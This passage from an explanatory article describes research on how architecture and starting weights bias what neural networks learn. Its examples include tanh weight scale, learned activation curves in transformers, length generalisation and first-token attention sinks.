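The size of the starting weights can therefore have a lasting effect on a tanh network. In the photograph experiments, it changed the trained function even though Teney and colleagues used Adam, which largely erased the starting scale in Das and colleagues' ResNets. The average size of the weights changed little during training, and the networks in the photograph experiments had no normalisation to cancel its effect. How much of the starting scale remains after training with a given method thus depends partly on the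 architecture.

### When a preference for complexity helps

Teney and colleagues also adjusted the bias without changing the starting weights. They multiplied the input to every unit by a constant α, so that a tanh unit computed tanh(αz) instead of tanh(z). This constant stays fixed during training, which makes it part of the architecture. In a random network, a larger α generally makes the function more complicated, just as larger weights do.

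In one task, the inputs were whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the correct label depended on the remainder after dividing their sum by M. A smaller M makes the label change more often as the sum rises, so M = 4 is harder than M = 10 for a network biased toward smooth functions. ReLU networks learned the task for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4, they fitted the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones.

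Some of the networks with other units learned all three versions when α was well chosen. With Gaussian units, the best α was larger for the more complicated versions. Other types of unit did badly whatever the value of α. The right level of complexity is therefore not enough by itself, because two equally complicated functions can have very different shapes.

In another experiment, Teney and colleagues gave networks two ways to fit the same training data. Each image showed a handwritten digit next to a grey band, and the network had to predict the digit's value as a number. The band's brightness also indicated the answer, except in 3 per cent of the training images, where it was random. They tested the networks on images in which only the digit or only the band indicated the right answer.

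When α was small, the networks relied on the band, which is the simpler clue. They recognised the digit best at an intermediate α and less well at larger values. The best α depends on the user's aim. Recognising digits requires the more complicated rule, but a preference for complexity would be harmful if the simple clue were the reliable one.

### Changing a transformer's nonlinear functions

*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to transformers. A standard transformer has two main nonlinear steps. The activation function, usually a smooth relative of ReLU called GELU, acts on values at each position, and softmax sets how strongly each position attends to the others. The researchers replaced both with adjustable curves made of straight segments.

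In the first stage, the researchers learned a set of curves for a particular task. Several networks with different seeds shared the curves, which made the curves less likely to adapt to one network's weights. The researchers trained the weights on one part of the data and the curves on another. In the second stage, they fixed the curves, drew new random weights and trained the network as usual. No trained weights carried over, so any advantage had to come from the new architecture.

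On four-digit addition and nested arithmetic problems, the new transformers learned two to three times as fast as standard ones. Teney and colleagues had raised the standard transformers' learning rate to the highest stable value for each task, so a needlessly low learning rate does not explain the difference. On the nested problems, standard transformers fitted the training examples but still made mistakes on new ones, and the new curves solved this. On some tasks, the new curves also reduced large differences between seeds.

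The researchers also tested whether transformers could copy sequences longer than any they had trained on. They trained the weights on sequences of 2 to 10 tokens and tested them on sequences of 16 to 20. A standard transformer failed completely on unseen lengths. ALiBi, an existing modification that reduces attention to distant tokens, helped somewhat, and ALiBi with learned curves did better but was still imperfect.

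The curves were adjusted on sequences of up to 15 tokens, so some of the improvement may come from this extra information, which the standard transformer never received. But the information could reach the final network only through the shape of the curves, since the network's weights were trained on sequences of at most 10 tokens. The experiment is therefore evidence that an architecture can carry a bias learned from data.

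The curves learned for one algorithmic task rarely helped with another, except when the tasks were closely related, such as addition with the digits in normal or reversed order. Many did worse than the standard functions.

The gains on language were much smaller. Teney and colleagues compared 12 sizes of transformer on a collection of simple children's stories. Next-token accuracy changed by between −0.1 and +0.6 percentage points in ten of them, and rose by more than 2 points in the other two, which were both among the widest. The advantage was generally largest early in training and then shrank. The gains were larger on computer code than on English text, and curves learned on one language dataset worked about equally well on others.

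These networks are tiny by current standards, and Teney and colleagues acknowledge that the effects might disappear with more data. The standard functions therefore seem close to the best choice for language, at least among those this method can represent.

### Whether the dataset determines the result

The language results come fairly close to Betker's claim that only the dataset matters. Teney and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which found that small differences in design have little effect on the performance of large language models. If a network trains on enough text, the data largely determine what it should predict for similar text.

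Networks that make similar predictions can still work differently inside. Many trained transformers attend heavily to the first token of a sequence, even when it means nothing. Li and colleagues attribute this to the architecture. Untrained attention roughly averages the values of the tokens so far, so its output at position i has about 1/i of the variance of a single value. The first token has no earlier tokens to average with, so its output has higher variance than the others even before training.

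To remove this difference, Li and colleagues multiplied the attention output at position i by √(i/T), where T is the maximum length, and trained a small LLaMA-2 model from scratch. Many attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) in the standard model gave the first token more than a quarter of their attention, but almost none did in the modified model. Perplexity hardly changed, going from 21.3 to 21.0 on one set of text and from 30.4 to 30.5 on another. Li and colleagues attribute the focus on the first token to the state of the network before training. However, their correction stayed in place throughout training, so the result is better evidence for a lasting effect of the architecture than of the starting weights.

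Betker's claim is weaker for small datasets, even when the test inputs resemble the training inputs. Das and colleagues took their training and test photographs from the same collection. Networks trained with slow SGD fitted the training photographs at every scale, but their accuracy on new photographs depended on the scale. The tuned recipe removed these differences in accuracy, so Betker could reply that better training solves the problem. But then the training settings would have affected more than efficiency, as they did in Mingard and colleagues' tanh networks.

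The claim is weakest for unfamiliar inputs. In the experiment with digits and grey bands, every network trained on the same images, and α determined whether it followed the digit or the band when the two disagreed. More training images with misleading bands would have made that conflict familiar and probably led the networks to follow the digit. The architecture would still influence the answer wherever more than one rule fit the larger dataset.
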